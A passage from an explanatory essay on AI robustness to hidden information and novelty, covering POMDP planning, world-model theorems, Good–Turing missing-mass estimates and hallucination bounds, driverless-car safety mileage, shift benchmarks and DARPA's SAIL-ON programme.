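| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 |
| 4 | 99.9% | +9.9 |

The *value of information* is how much a piece of information raises an agent's expected reward. If the agent must open a door after listening once, that listen is worth 38.5 points, and the penalty for listening is 1 point. A second listen is worth nothing if the agent must then open a door whatever it hears. The agent hears the two growls from different doors 25.5% of the time, which returns its expected reward to −45. Averaging over agreement and disagreement gives −6.5, the same as after one listen.

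The second listen becomes valuable when the agent can listen again if the first two disagree. An agent that listens until one side leads by two needs about 2.7 listens on average and earns about 4.0 points after subtracting the penalty for listening. Waiting for a lead of three takes about 4.2 listens and earns about 5.2 points, which is the best possible result in a single game if later rewards count in full. Waiting for a lead of four earns only 4.2 points, because the extra listening loses more points than the remaining risk of a wrong choice would.

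The same calculation applies to a chatbot deciding whether to ask a question, a nurse deciding whether to take a second temperature reading, and a robot that explores to fill gaps in its map. If the triage program would send the patient straight to a doctor at any temperature, a new reading has no value for that decision. A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that every action affects both the world and what the agent knows: a robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

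### What exact planning costs and assumes

A plan has to specify what to do after each possible observation, so the number of possible plans grows very quickly as plans get longer. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 three-step plans and about 14 million four-step plans.

Kaelbling and colleagues discard most possible plans by using the fact that each plan's value is a straight-line function of the agent's belief. In the tiger problem, for example, opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110p, where p is the probability that the tiger is behind it. The value of the best plan at each belief is the upper edge of all these lines, so an algorithm can ignore any plan whose line never reaches that edge. The edge is shaped like a bowl, lowest in the middle, where the agent is most uncertain. Information is useful because it moves the agent's belief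 toward the higher sides. Exact planning is still infeasible for many problems with only a few states, so practical systems approximate.

The more serious limitation for robustness is that this planning assumes a complete and correct model. Suppose listening is only 60% accurate, but the agent's model uses 85%. After hearing three more growls from one door than from the other, the agent calculates a 99.5% probability that the other door is safe. The true probability is 77%, and opening that door loses about 15 points on average. It is worse still if the model leaves out a possibility, such as a tiger behind each door. The agent then gives that possibility a starting probability of zero, and because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, it stays at zero whatever the agent hears.

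Poker and the board game Stratego are useful comparisons because their rules are public and only the cards or the ranks of the pieces are hidden. Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. Stratego hides much more, since each player has 40 pieces of unknown rank to the opponent. DeepMind's DeepNash reached human expert level at Stratego in 2022, and in late 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a program that plays it far better than the best people.

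An opponent makes the belief state harder to compute. A large bet is evidence of a strong hand only if the opponent rarely bluffs, and how often the opponent bluffs may depend on how the program responds. Strong programs therefore randomize, so that their own bets do not reveal their cards. Their developers also know the rules exactly, which is rare elsewhere, so they can run as many practice games as their computing budget allows, under the same rules as the real game. A hospital cannot generate next year's patients this way. The success of these programs shows that excellent play is possible even when a great deal of information is hidden, but it is weak evidence about situations in which the rules themselves are unknown. If someone removed the four aces from the deck without the program's knowledge, a poker program would continue to assign probabilities to hands that could no longer occur.

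### When the missing information is how the world works

Unknown rules can be treated as one more hidden part of the state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) does this for *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In its example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the window of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that clearly marks the otters. During training, the robot learns to read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so following the map earns more reward than peeking. In a new zoo, it may misread an unfamiliar drawing. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, but standard training has taught it to rely on the map.

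The map shows everything the robot needs, so by the usual definition the zoo is fully observable. But the robot trained in too few zoos to learn how to read every map. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability. They model it as an *epistemic POMDP* ("epistemic" means "concerning knowledge"). Many environments are consistent with the training data, each with some probability. At the start of each episode, one is drawn at random, and the agent isn't told which, just as it isn't told which door hides the tiger. They prove that a policy's expected reward in this model equals its expected reward in the real environment, provided that the probabilities assigned before training were right.

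Standard RL training can fail to teach an agent to change its guess after a wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues showed this with a task in which an agent sees a small picture of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total. They trained a standard RL agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended. This habit had not lowered its score during training, because the agent had learned the right category for every training picture.

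Two variants of the agent behaved identically to it in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely. The second strategy is the best possible, and it loses at most nine points per picture, whereas an agent that repeats itself can lose 20.

An agent without memory cannot rule out categories it has already tried, but it can make fewer wrong guesses by randomizing. Suppose one category has a probability of 0.8 and another has 0.2. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best memoryless agent guesses each category in proportion to the square root of its probability, which here means 2/3 of the time for the first and 1/3 for the second. It makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. An agent with memory tries the more likely category first and then the other, and averages 0.2 wrong guesses.

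The best choice under this kind of uncertainty may not be the best action in any candidate environment. One proof uses two equally likely candidates. One action earns 1 point in the first candidate and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and doing nothing earns 0. For a doctor, the two actions might be drugs for two diseases with the same symptoms. A doctor who knew the disease would always prescribe, but one who has no way to find out would lose half a point on average with either drug and should prescribe neither. A policy can also be right in most candidates and still be a bad choice. If it earns 1 point in 99 of 100 equally likely candidates and loses 200 in the last one, it loses about 1 point on average.

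Ghosh and colleagues also built a practical approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on a different random sample of the training levels, and penalizes each policy for departing too far from a combined one. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. They tested LEEP with 200 training levels on four games from Procgen, a set of video games that generates new levels automatically. LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard RL method, in three games and about the same in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO did worse on new levels than moving at random, but LEEP did not.

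These results are from 2021, and the networks were small by later standards. Ghosh and colleagues describe LEEP as a crude approximation, since four policies can represent only a few of the possible environments. The maze result is still instructive because it shows that moving at random at least keeps an agent from repeating the same mistake forever.

### Keeping a belief about the conditions as well

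LEEP prepares a fixed policy in advance. An agent with a belief state can instead infer during use which conditions it faces. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a delivery rover that learned its job in cities with mild weather and must then work elsewhere, where friction and visibility may differ. They call each set of conditions a *domain* and propose that the agent keep one joint belief over states and domains.

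The belief has to cover position and friction jointly because the same observation is evidence about both. Suppose the rover drives for ten seconds and the next landmark does not appear. It may have started farther back than it estimated, or its wheels may be slipping on an icy road. If one explanation is true, the other is less likely, and separate beliefs about position and friction cannot represent this. The update is the same as before, except that the transition probabilities now depend on the domain.

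Ceriscioli and Mohan represent each shift as an intervention on one or more parts of a causal model, such as the part that determines friction. They prove that the graph of the best plan's value is still a bowl made of flat pieces, so algorithms that use this shape still apply. The result is theoretical, with no experiments. The problem can still be large. With 1,000 positions and 20 domains, for example, the rover has to track 20,000 probabilities instead of 1,000. It can recognize only the shifts that its designers included among the possible domains.

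Even a shift on that list may be impossible to identify. Ceriscioli and Mohan consider a fair coin that somebody alters so that it lands heads three times out of four. The alteration may turn half of all tails into heads, or it may turn every tail into heads and half of all heads into tails. Both changes produce the same results from a fair coin, so they are observationally equivalent. If the coin had already landed heads 90% of the time, the first change would raise that to 95% and the second would lower it to 55%.

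### Does robustness require a world model?

A correct belief state is enough for acting well, but it may not be necessary. Perhaps an agent could learn good habits for a wide range of conditions without a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts what each action leads to. Several theorems address this question, with performance measured by *regret*, the expected reward of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. In the tiger problem, for example, opening a door at a lead of two earns about 4.0 and the best policy earns about 5.2, so the regret is about 1.2.

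Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent with low regret under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model represents which variables influence which others, and how strongly. Their main assumptions are these:

- The environment consists of variables, such as diseases, treatments and symptoms, and the list includes every common cause of any two of them.
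- The agent makes a decision that does not change the variables on which its score depends. Diagnosing a patient fits this assumption, but treating one does not.
- No single policy is best in every possible environment.
- The agent has low regret after every *local intervention*, which changes one variable by a rule that ignores all the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. It knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

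Under these assumptions, except in rare, finely tuned environments, someone who sees only the agent's policies can reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the score. If the agent is optimal, the reconstruction is exact. If the agent has some regret, the reconstruction may miss some weak causal links, and the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small.

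The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. As a simplified example, suppose a doctor should treat for an infection whenever its probability is above one half, and a fifth of patients have it. The doctor treats nobody, so an observer can infer only that fewer than half of patients are infected. Now suppose a simulation gives each patient the infection with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. The share of infected patients becomes q + (1 − q)/5, which reaches one half at q = 0.375. An observer who sees the doctor's decisions change at that point can calculate that the original share was a fifth.

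The theorem also implies that some kinds of robustness are impossible. In a hospital's records, influenza and fever occur together. A drug that suppresses fever does not cure influenza, because influenza causes the fever. Records of which patients had both do not generally reveal which one causes the other. An agent must have this right to handle every change to either variable, so if the training data and the designers' other knowledge do not settle it, no training method can guarantee that the agent will handle every such change.

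The main weakness of the result is that it requires low regret after local interventions on all the variables, whereas a claim of robustness may cover only a few kinds of shift. Richens and Everitt expect agents with narrower robustness to have learned less complete causal knowledge. They prove that the policies contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent stores a separate model and consults it.

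### What the tests force an agent to represent

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the demands. The agent needs low regret only on average over a collection of tests, it may act randomly, and it may see only part of the state. Each test specifies some actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether the result will follow. For example, the triage program might bet on whether a patient's fever will fall within a day of taking a certain drug. Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best achievable success rate. If the true probability of the result differs from one half by m, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, this regret is

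δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

The best bet succeeds with probability ½ + m and the agent with probability ½ + m − 2mw, so the loss is 2mw out of ½ + m.

Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent makes the worse bet on clear tests. Suppose half the tests are clear, meaning that their results have a probability of at least 80% or at most 20%, so m is at least 0.3. Then w is at most δ/0.75 on each clear test. If the average regret over all tests is 3%, the average over the clear tests is at most 6%. The agent then makes the worse bet on at most 8% of the clear tests, which it can only do by making predictions in some form.

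The agent must also remember whatever these predictions depend on. Suppose two patients look identical now, but only one took the drug yesterday, and the right bet is clear for each patient but opposite for the two. If the agent's memory is the same for both patients, it must bet with the same probabilities on both, so its chance of being wrong about one plus its chance of being wrong about the other equals 1. With the numbers above, its average regret on the pair is at least 37.5%. An agent with lower average regret than this on such pairs must have a memory that distinguishes the two patients.

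A bet at even odds shows only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs two environments in which an optimal agent makes identical bets even though the underlying probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, a tester has to offer each bet at many odds and note where the agent changes sides, as in the doctor example. For an agent with no regret, ten evenly spaced thresholds determine each probability to within about 0.05 on average.

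When the agent sees the full state, we can use its choices to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state, although the error bound is loose. The agent bets in advance on how often an action will produce a given result in n attempts. With the same margin of 0.3 and an average regret of 3%, the estimated probabilities are off by at most about 0.24 on average for 100 attempts and 0.06 for 10,000. With a single attempt, the agent needs no accurate model, because a simple rule may be enough to choose the better side of the bet.

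Nayebi states that all these results depend on the tests, since no theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish between situations when the difference never matters to its goals. If no test involves the drug, the triage program can have zero regret without recording who took it. So evidence that a system has a world model for its tested tasks is not evidence that the model covers a disease or a road user that no test included.

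*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must discover which domain they are in. It proves that if two domains lead to the same state but require different actions there, an agent that is close enough to optimal in both must reach that state with different memories in each domain.

They illustrate this with ForkWorld, a small maze in which a corridor leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and the agent knows which. In half of the episodes, however, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals it. Averaged over eight training runs, the agents reached the correct end in these shares of the test episodes:

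| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Memory of the last few steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network (carries a memory from step to step) | 75–78%, depending on input |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

An agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by committing to one arm, but this one did worse because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals, since the same observation required opposite actions in different episodes. The recurrent network reached only 78% even when it was told about the controls, so missing information does not fully explain its failures.

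Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the agents' internal activity revealed which controls were in force. When agents first reached the fork, a simple classifier reading this activity did no better than chance. After they had entered an arm and come back, it was right 97–100% of the time for the agents with memory and still at chance for the one without. Memory helped only after the agent had tried a control and seen the result. This limits how the theorem applies here, because the theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each domain. That policy would choose correctly on first reaching the fork, which no agent could do without knowing the controls.

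### When simple reactions are enough

The contrary view is that an agent can often be robust without modelling its environment. A thermostat represents only the current temperature, yet it keeps a room near 20 degrees through cold nights, open windows and crowded parties. In some tests that introduce novelty, agents have also coped without detecting the change.

Under these theorems, an agent can sometimes act well without knowing which situation it is in. Yamin and colleagues require separate memories only when no action is good enough in both domains. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues point out that an agent can ignore its uncertainty about which candidate environment it is in when a single policy is best in all of them. A delivery robot that stops whenever anything comes within a metre does not need to know whether the object is a bicycle or a Onewheel, as long as stopping is safe for both.

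This kind of robustness holds only when the same reaction suits every case. For example, a robot that reacts only to nearby objects cannot tell a pavement from a railway crossing, where stopping is a poor response. To tell them apart, it would need a sensor reading or a memory that differs between the two, and training that encourages it to use that information. Designers can therefore choose simple reactions when they know that the same reaction will be acceptable in all the conditions in which the system will work, but this is difficult to know because they may not have seen all of those conditions.

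## How much of the world will a system not have seen?

Designers who have not seen every condition can still estimate how often new ones will turn up. Suppose the hospital wants to know what share of next year's patients will have a diagnosis that appears nowhere in its records. The number of diagnoses that appear exactly once in those records is a good guide to that share.

### Counting what appeared once

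The *missing mass* is the probability that the next case is of a kind not yet seen. The *Good–Turing estimate* of it is the number of kinds seen exactly once (*singletons*) divided by the number of observations. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a hospital has 10,000 records with one diagnosis each, and 300 diagnoses occur only once, the estimate is 300/10,000, so about 3% of future patients should have a diagnosis that the hospital has not yet recorded.

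To see why this works, take one record out of the pile and pretend that it belongs to the next patient. The diagnosis is new to the other 9,999 records only if it is a singleton. If you do this with every record in turn, the "next patient" has a new diagnosis 300 times out of 10,000. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give the identity behind this argument. Write p(x) for the probability of diagnosis x, G<sub>n</sub> for the estimate from n records and M<sub>n−1</sub> for the missing mass after n − 1 records. The averages of the two are equal:

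E[G<sub>n</sub>] = Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) (1 − p(x))<sup>n−1</sup> = E[M<sub>n−1</sub>]

Each term in the sum is the probability that one patient has diagnosis x and the other n − 1 patients do not. The procedure is a form of cross-validation. Cross-validation works here because the question is about further cases from the same source, but it could not show how the sine wave continued outside its training window.

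The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If the hospital records only "fever" or "no fever", it will have no singletons and the estimate will be 0%. If it counts every differently worded complaint as a separate kind, nearly every record will be a singleton and the estimate will be close to 100%. Neither figure is much use, so the hospital should choose categories that group patients who need the same treatment. Somebody must also recognize a new kind when it appears. Dietterich's insect program put everything in the net, including leaves and twigs, into one of 54 groups, so a count based on its output could never include a 55th.

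### How far off the estimate can be

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote a guarantee that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, the missing mass M and the estimate GT from N independent observations satisfy

|M − GT| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 · √( ln(4/γ) / N ).

For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and ln(4/γ) is about 4.38. With 10,000 records, the right-hand side is 0.0001 + 2.42 × 0.0209, or about 5 percentage points, so the hospital's estimate of 3% shows only that the missing mass is below about 8%. With a million records, the right-hand side falls to about 0.5 points.

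The guarantee is conservative because it must hold for every possible set of probabilities. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.62/n, even in the worst case. For 10,000 records, the square root of that bound is about 0.8 percentage points, so the typical error is much smaller than the guarantee suggests. The same paper proves that no method can have a worst-case average squared error below about 0.25/n, or about 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 records after taking the square root.

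An error of half a percentage point matters little if the missing mass is 3%, but it makes the estimate useless if the missing mass is 0.01%. For rare events, we want the error to be small in proportion to the quantity being estimated. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can achieve this for every distribution, however much data it has. They start with diagnoses that are each half as common as the one before, then split each rare diagnosis into two variants, one with a quarter of the cases and the other with three quarters, without revealing which is which.

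Suppose the records contain the first variant of some diagnosis, but not the second variant or anything rarer. The missing mass is 1.25 times the probability of that diagnosis if the first variant is more common, and 1.75 times if the second is. The records can be identical in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate and must be wrong by at least a sixth in one of them. More records only move the problem to a rarer diagnosis. The theorem is much weaker than this example, since it guarantees only an error above 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%. It shows that no method can become arbitrarily accurate on every distribution, but estimates may still be useful in practice.

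### Heavy tails

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if rare kinds together make up a large share of the cases. The Good–Turing estimate has a smaller relative error when the tail is heavy. If the tail is light, for example because each diagnosis is half as common as the one before, a large set of records contains on average about 1.4 singletons (diagnoses that appear only once), whatever its size, so one more or fewer changes the estimate greatly. With a heavy tail, the number of singletons keeps growing as records accumulate, so chance matters less. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) shows that for tails that roughly follow a power law, no other method converges appreciably faster than Good–Turing.

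Heavy tails make failures harder to eliminate, though. Suppose a driverless car can fail in 10,000 ways, and the second most common is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The table compares this with a light tail, in which each way of failing is half as frequent as the one before.

| Commonest failures fixed | Share of failures left, heavy tail | Share of failures left, light tail |
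|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 47% | almost none |
| 1,000 | 24% | almost none |

Under the heavy tail, the engineers would have to fix about 3,760 different problems to remove 90% of the failures. Each problem would also be rarer than the last, so they would need more driving to find it and to check the repair.

The same difficulty affects data collection. With a light tail like the one above, doubling the number of records roughly halves the missing mass. If the frequency of the kth kind is proportional to 1/k², the hospital needs four times as many records to halve the missing mass, and even more if the tail is heavier.

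### False statements and facts seen once

Suppose the kinds are facts and the records are a language model's training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses the missing mass to explain why models produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. A person's birthday is a typical case, because it can't be worked out from other facts about the person. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but a less famous person's may appear only in one obituary.

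If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are singletons, about 20% of further statements from the same source should concern people whose birthdays the text does not contain. A model that imitates the source closely will state birthdays for such people just as often. It has no information about those dates, so it will get about one in 365 right.

Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound for models that generate text without a prompt, assuming that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to questions and to the answer "I don't know". It applies to a *base model*, which is a model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, its error rate is, with probability at least 99%, no lower than

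sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. For all the answers to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold, δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and how often they occur in the source. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small in a base model, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

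The corrections matter unless the dataset is very large. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion.

The errors can all concern facts missing from the training text rather than the singletons. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorizes every birthday in its training text, including those that appear once, and guesses only when it must state one it has not seen. Its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly the best possible for facts of this kind.

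Singletons are only part of the explanation for hallucination. The argument does not cover arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new numbers, and it does not explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear in several places, so invented references are not statistically necessary. Models have invented them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible reason.

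Kalai and Vempala also observe that in power-law data, a constant share of distinct entities often appears only once, even as the dataset grows. The missing mass, however, depends on these singletons as a share of all observations. In the 1/k² example, about half of the distinct diagnoses on record would always be singletons, but the missing mass would still shrink.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models do not have to hallucinate. A system could look up answers in a database and reply "I don't know" when it finds none. It would then abstain more often than its training data does, which makes it miscalibrated by their definition. They attribute much of the guessing that remains after later training to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

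### Does calibration cause the problem?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a miscalibrated model can be subject to the same problem. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text. They keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If K is the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen ones, then with probability at least 1 − d,

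false-statement rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(dU)).

For example, suppose there are at least a thousand unseen statements for every true one. Then, with 95% confidence, at least 98% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. A model with an innovation rate of 10% would therefore make false statements at least 9.8% of the time, whether or not it was calibrated.

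The size of the training text does not appear separately in this bound. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the text grows and eventually guarantees nothing, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. They ruled this out only by adding another assumption. Das and Srivastava show without that assumption that more text alone does not help as long as the model still produces unseen statements at the same rate.

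Expressing the result in terms of missing mass, however, requires dividing by K + 1. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, the result then guarantees only that a perfectly calibrated model will hallucinate at least about 0.00002% of the time. The result is informative mainly when the developer can measure the innovation rate directly.

Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very simple models that choose each word based on the few words before it. They trained these models on 2,350 short customer reviews, then asked human and language-model judges whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed this test closely tracked the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about modern language models, and the judges were not asked whether the outputs were true.

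The main weakness is that the result assumes all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned to add can write thousands of correct sums that were not in its training text. Das and Srivastava accept that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination even in a model that keeps producing new statements. Their result strengthens the argument about birthdays, but it does not show that saying something new is generally unsafe.

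### When the harm has not happened yet

Singletons reveal little about a specific harm that has never occurred, such as a driverless car killing somebody. But a record without any such event still limits how frequent it can be. Suppose the event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never happens is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the largest p that is still compatible with such a record at the 95% level, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

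n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. By this *rule of three*, if an event has not happened in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. After 3,000 patients without a fatal error, for example, the hospital can say only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied the same calculation to driverless cars. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's much larger one, had driven about 1.3 million miles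 by 2015 without killing anyone. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times human drivers' rate.

Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because a good fleet could easily fail the test. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing the distance without a death. Cars twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and cars ten times as safe a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated what it would take to measure an imperfect fleet:

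| What the test must show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing the improvement. The crash figures are much smaller because human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Developers can therefore assess crash rates long before death rates, but a car that avoids minor collisions might still handle some rare and deadly situation badly.

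### Do the miles count as independent trials?

The 275 million miles are sufficient only if each mile is a fresh sample of the driving that the cars will later do. If a car drives the same 100-mile loop a million times, it covers 100 million miles, but its developers learn little about other roads. Cars that run the same software also share its weaknesses, so one unusual fog could cause many of them to fail at once. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Thomas (2016) adds that the crash comparison is valid only if the cars drive in the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers, which rules out a fleet that stays in sunny suburbs.

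These estimates also assume that the world stays the same. Good–Turing estimates how often existing but unrecorded kinds will appear. Singletons in today's records cannot reveal a disease that does not exist yet. The human benchmark for driving safety also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles for 1994, and *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (Kalra, 2017) gives 1.12 for 2015. With the second figure, the required distance would be about 267 million miles.

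The third assumption is that the software does not change. Suppose RAND's hypothetical fleet of a hundred cars gets an update every month. Each version then drives about 1.8 million miles, and a month without a death shows only that its death rate is probably below 164 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate. Adding up the miles from all versions gives a much tighter upper limit, but it assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous. Discarding the earlier miles is too strict if the update changed only the map display. Developers need other evidence about what an update changed before they can decide how much of the old record still applies.

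### Novelty and harm

The expected harm from new cases is the probability of each unseen kind of case multiplied by the harm the system would do in it, added up over all unseen kinds. Suppose one system encounters an unseen kind of case 3% of the time, at an average cost of $10. Another encounters one only once in 100,000 cases, but each costs $10 million. The expected cost per case is 30 cents for the first system and $100 for the second, even though the first encounters new cases 3,000 times as often.

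The Good–Turing argument can also be used to estimate harm. For each singleton, the hospital adds the harm the program would have done if that diagnosis had been missing from the records, instead of adding 1, and divides the total by the number of records as before. On average, this gives the expected harm from unseen kinds. But if most of that harm comes from a disease that affects one patient in a million, 10,000 records will contain a case of it only about 1% of the time. The estimate will usually be far too low, and far too high in the rare sample that includes the disease.

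## How can robustness be tested when the future cases are unknown?

A developer who writes a robustness test has already thought of every case in it. Suppose the hospital's developers want to know how the triage program would handle a disease that nobody has seen before. They can invent one, write up fifty fictional patients and check how the program triages them. But they probably relied on the same imagination when they designed the program, so neither the program nor the test accounts for a disease they could not have imagined.

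Holder and colleagues criticize much published work because the same people often design and evaluate an agent. They argue that such experiments misrepresent how the agent would perform in an open world, and that the resulting systems often fail in use. They also admit that the problem has no complete solution, because the true open-world tasks are those that nobody has considered yet, even in a simulation. Tests can still partly address it by making the source of the surprises more independent of the people who build the system.

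### Holding out hospitals, places and weather

A *shift benchmark* is a dataset whose test cases differ from its training cases in a known way. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published an early example, ImageNet-C, in 2019. It adds 15 kinds of damage to ordinary photographs, such as blur, snow and digital noise, each at five strengths. WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, uses differences that arose naturally. For example, its wildlife test photographs come from cameras in places that supplied no training photographs, and its tissue test images come from a hospital left out of training.

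A hospital left out of the training data is a better test of unforeseen cases than simulated snow, because nobody chose how the hospital differs. Its equipment, procedures and patients may all differ at once, in ways nobody anticipated. Developers can train on any condition they can simulate, and Dietterich mentions adding simulated snow, rain and pixel noise to training images as one way to learn better features. A vision system trained this way may pass the snow test and still fail in a dust storm.

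Most of these benchmarks change the inputs but not the possible answers. Tissue from the new hospital, for example, is still either tumour or normal. To test how a system handles new categories, researchers leave some categories out of its training. In one experiment that Dietterich describes, researchers trained a program on 80 of the 100 categories in a set of small photographs, then checked whether it could recognise pictures from the other 20 as unfamiliar. The hidden categories came from the same collection, so they were probably less strange than a leaf in a net of insects.

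### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on shifted data?

If a model's accuracy on familiar data predicted its accuracy on shifted data, developers could learn a good deal about how it would perform at a new hospital from tests at the old one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on both kinds of data and found that the two accuracies usually rise together. They found this pattern in satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS, and in variants of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It held across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training, and was more precise than existing theory would predict.

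Suppose one triage program correctly triages 85% of patients at its own hospital and 70% at a second hospital, and another program scores 90% and 78%. If accuracy at the second hospital follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy at the first, a third program that scores 95% at the first should score about 86% at the second. This pattern helps in choosing between programs, because the best one at the first hospital is also the best one at the second. But if the second hospital needs 90% accuracy, none of the three is good enough. The developers also needed patients from the second hospital to find the line, and a third hospital may have a different one.

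The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation for some kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17-WILDS, the tissue dataset in WILDS. For shifts like these, a higher score on familiar data is weaker evidence that a program will do better on the shifted data.

Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on a simplified model with normally distributed data. In that model, the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance, meaning how much each measurement varies and which measurements vary together. Developers cannot check this for a hospital whose data they do not have. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore reasonable evidence about performance under shifts similar to those where researchers have already found the correlation, and much weaker evidence about performance under others.

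### SAIL-ON: surprises from another team

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) ran from November 2019 to 2023. DARPA started it because, according to its programme summary, *SAIL-ON*, AI systems can beat champions at chess and Go, which have rigid rules, but adapt poorly to the changing conditions that troops face, such as an adversary's surprise actions or unfamiliar terrain. At launch, DARPA (2019) wanted agents that would recognize a change, characterize it, adapt to it and then update their model of the world.

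Ten teams designed agents and six other teams designed the tests. A firewall kept the agent designers from learning which changes the evaluators had prepared. Each agent also had to work in several domains, so a team could not design its agent around just one game. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, the shooting game ViZDoom, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), and tasks that involved recognizing images or activities. USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), an article about the Monopoly work, quotes one researcher as saying there was "no science of novelty" to build on.

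The programme therefore had to work out what kinds of novelty there are. After several revisions it settled on eight, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

| Type of novelty | What changes | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act on their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Things that do act on their own | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
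| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
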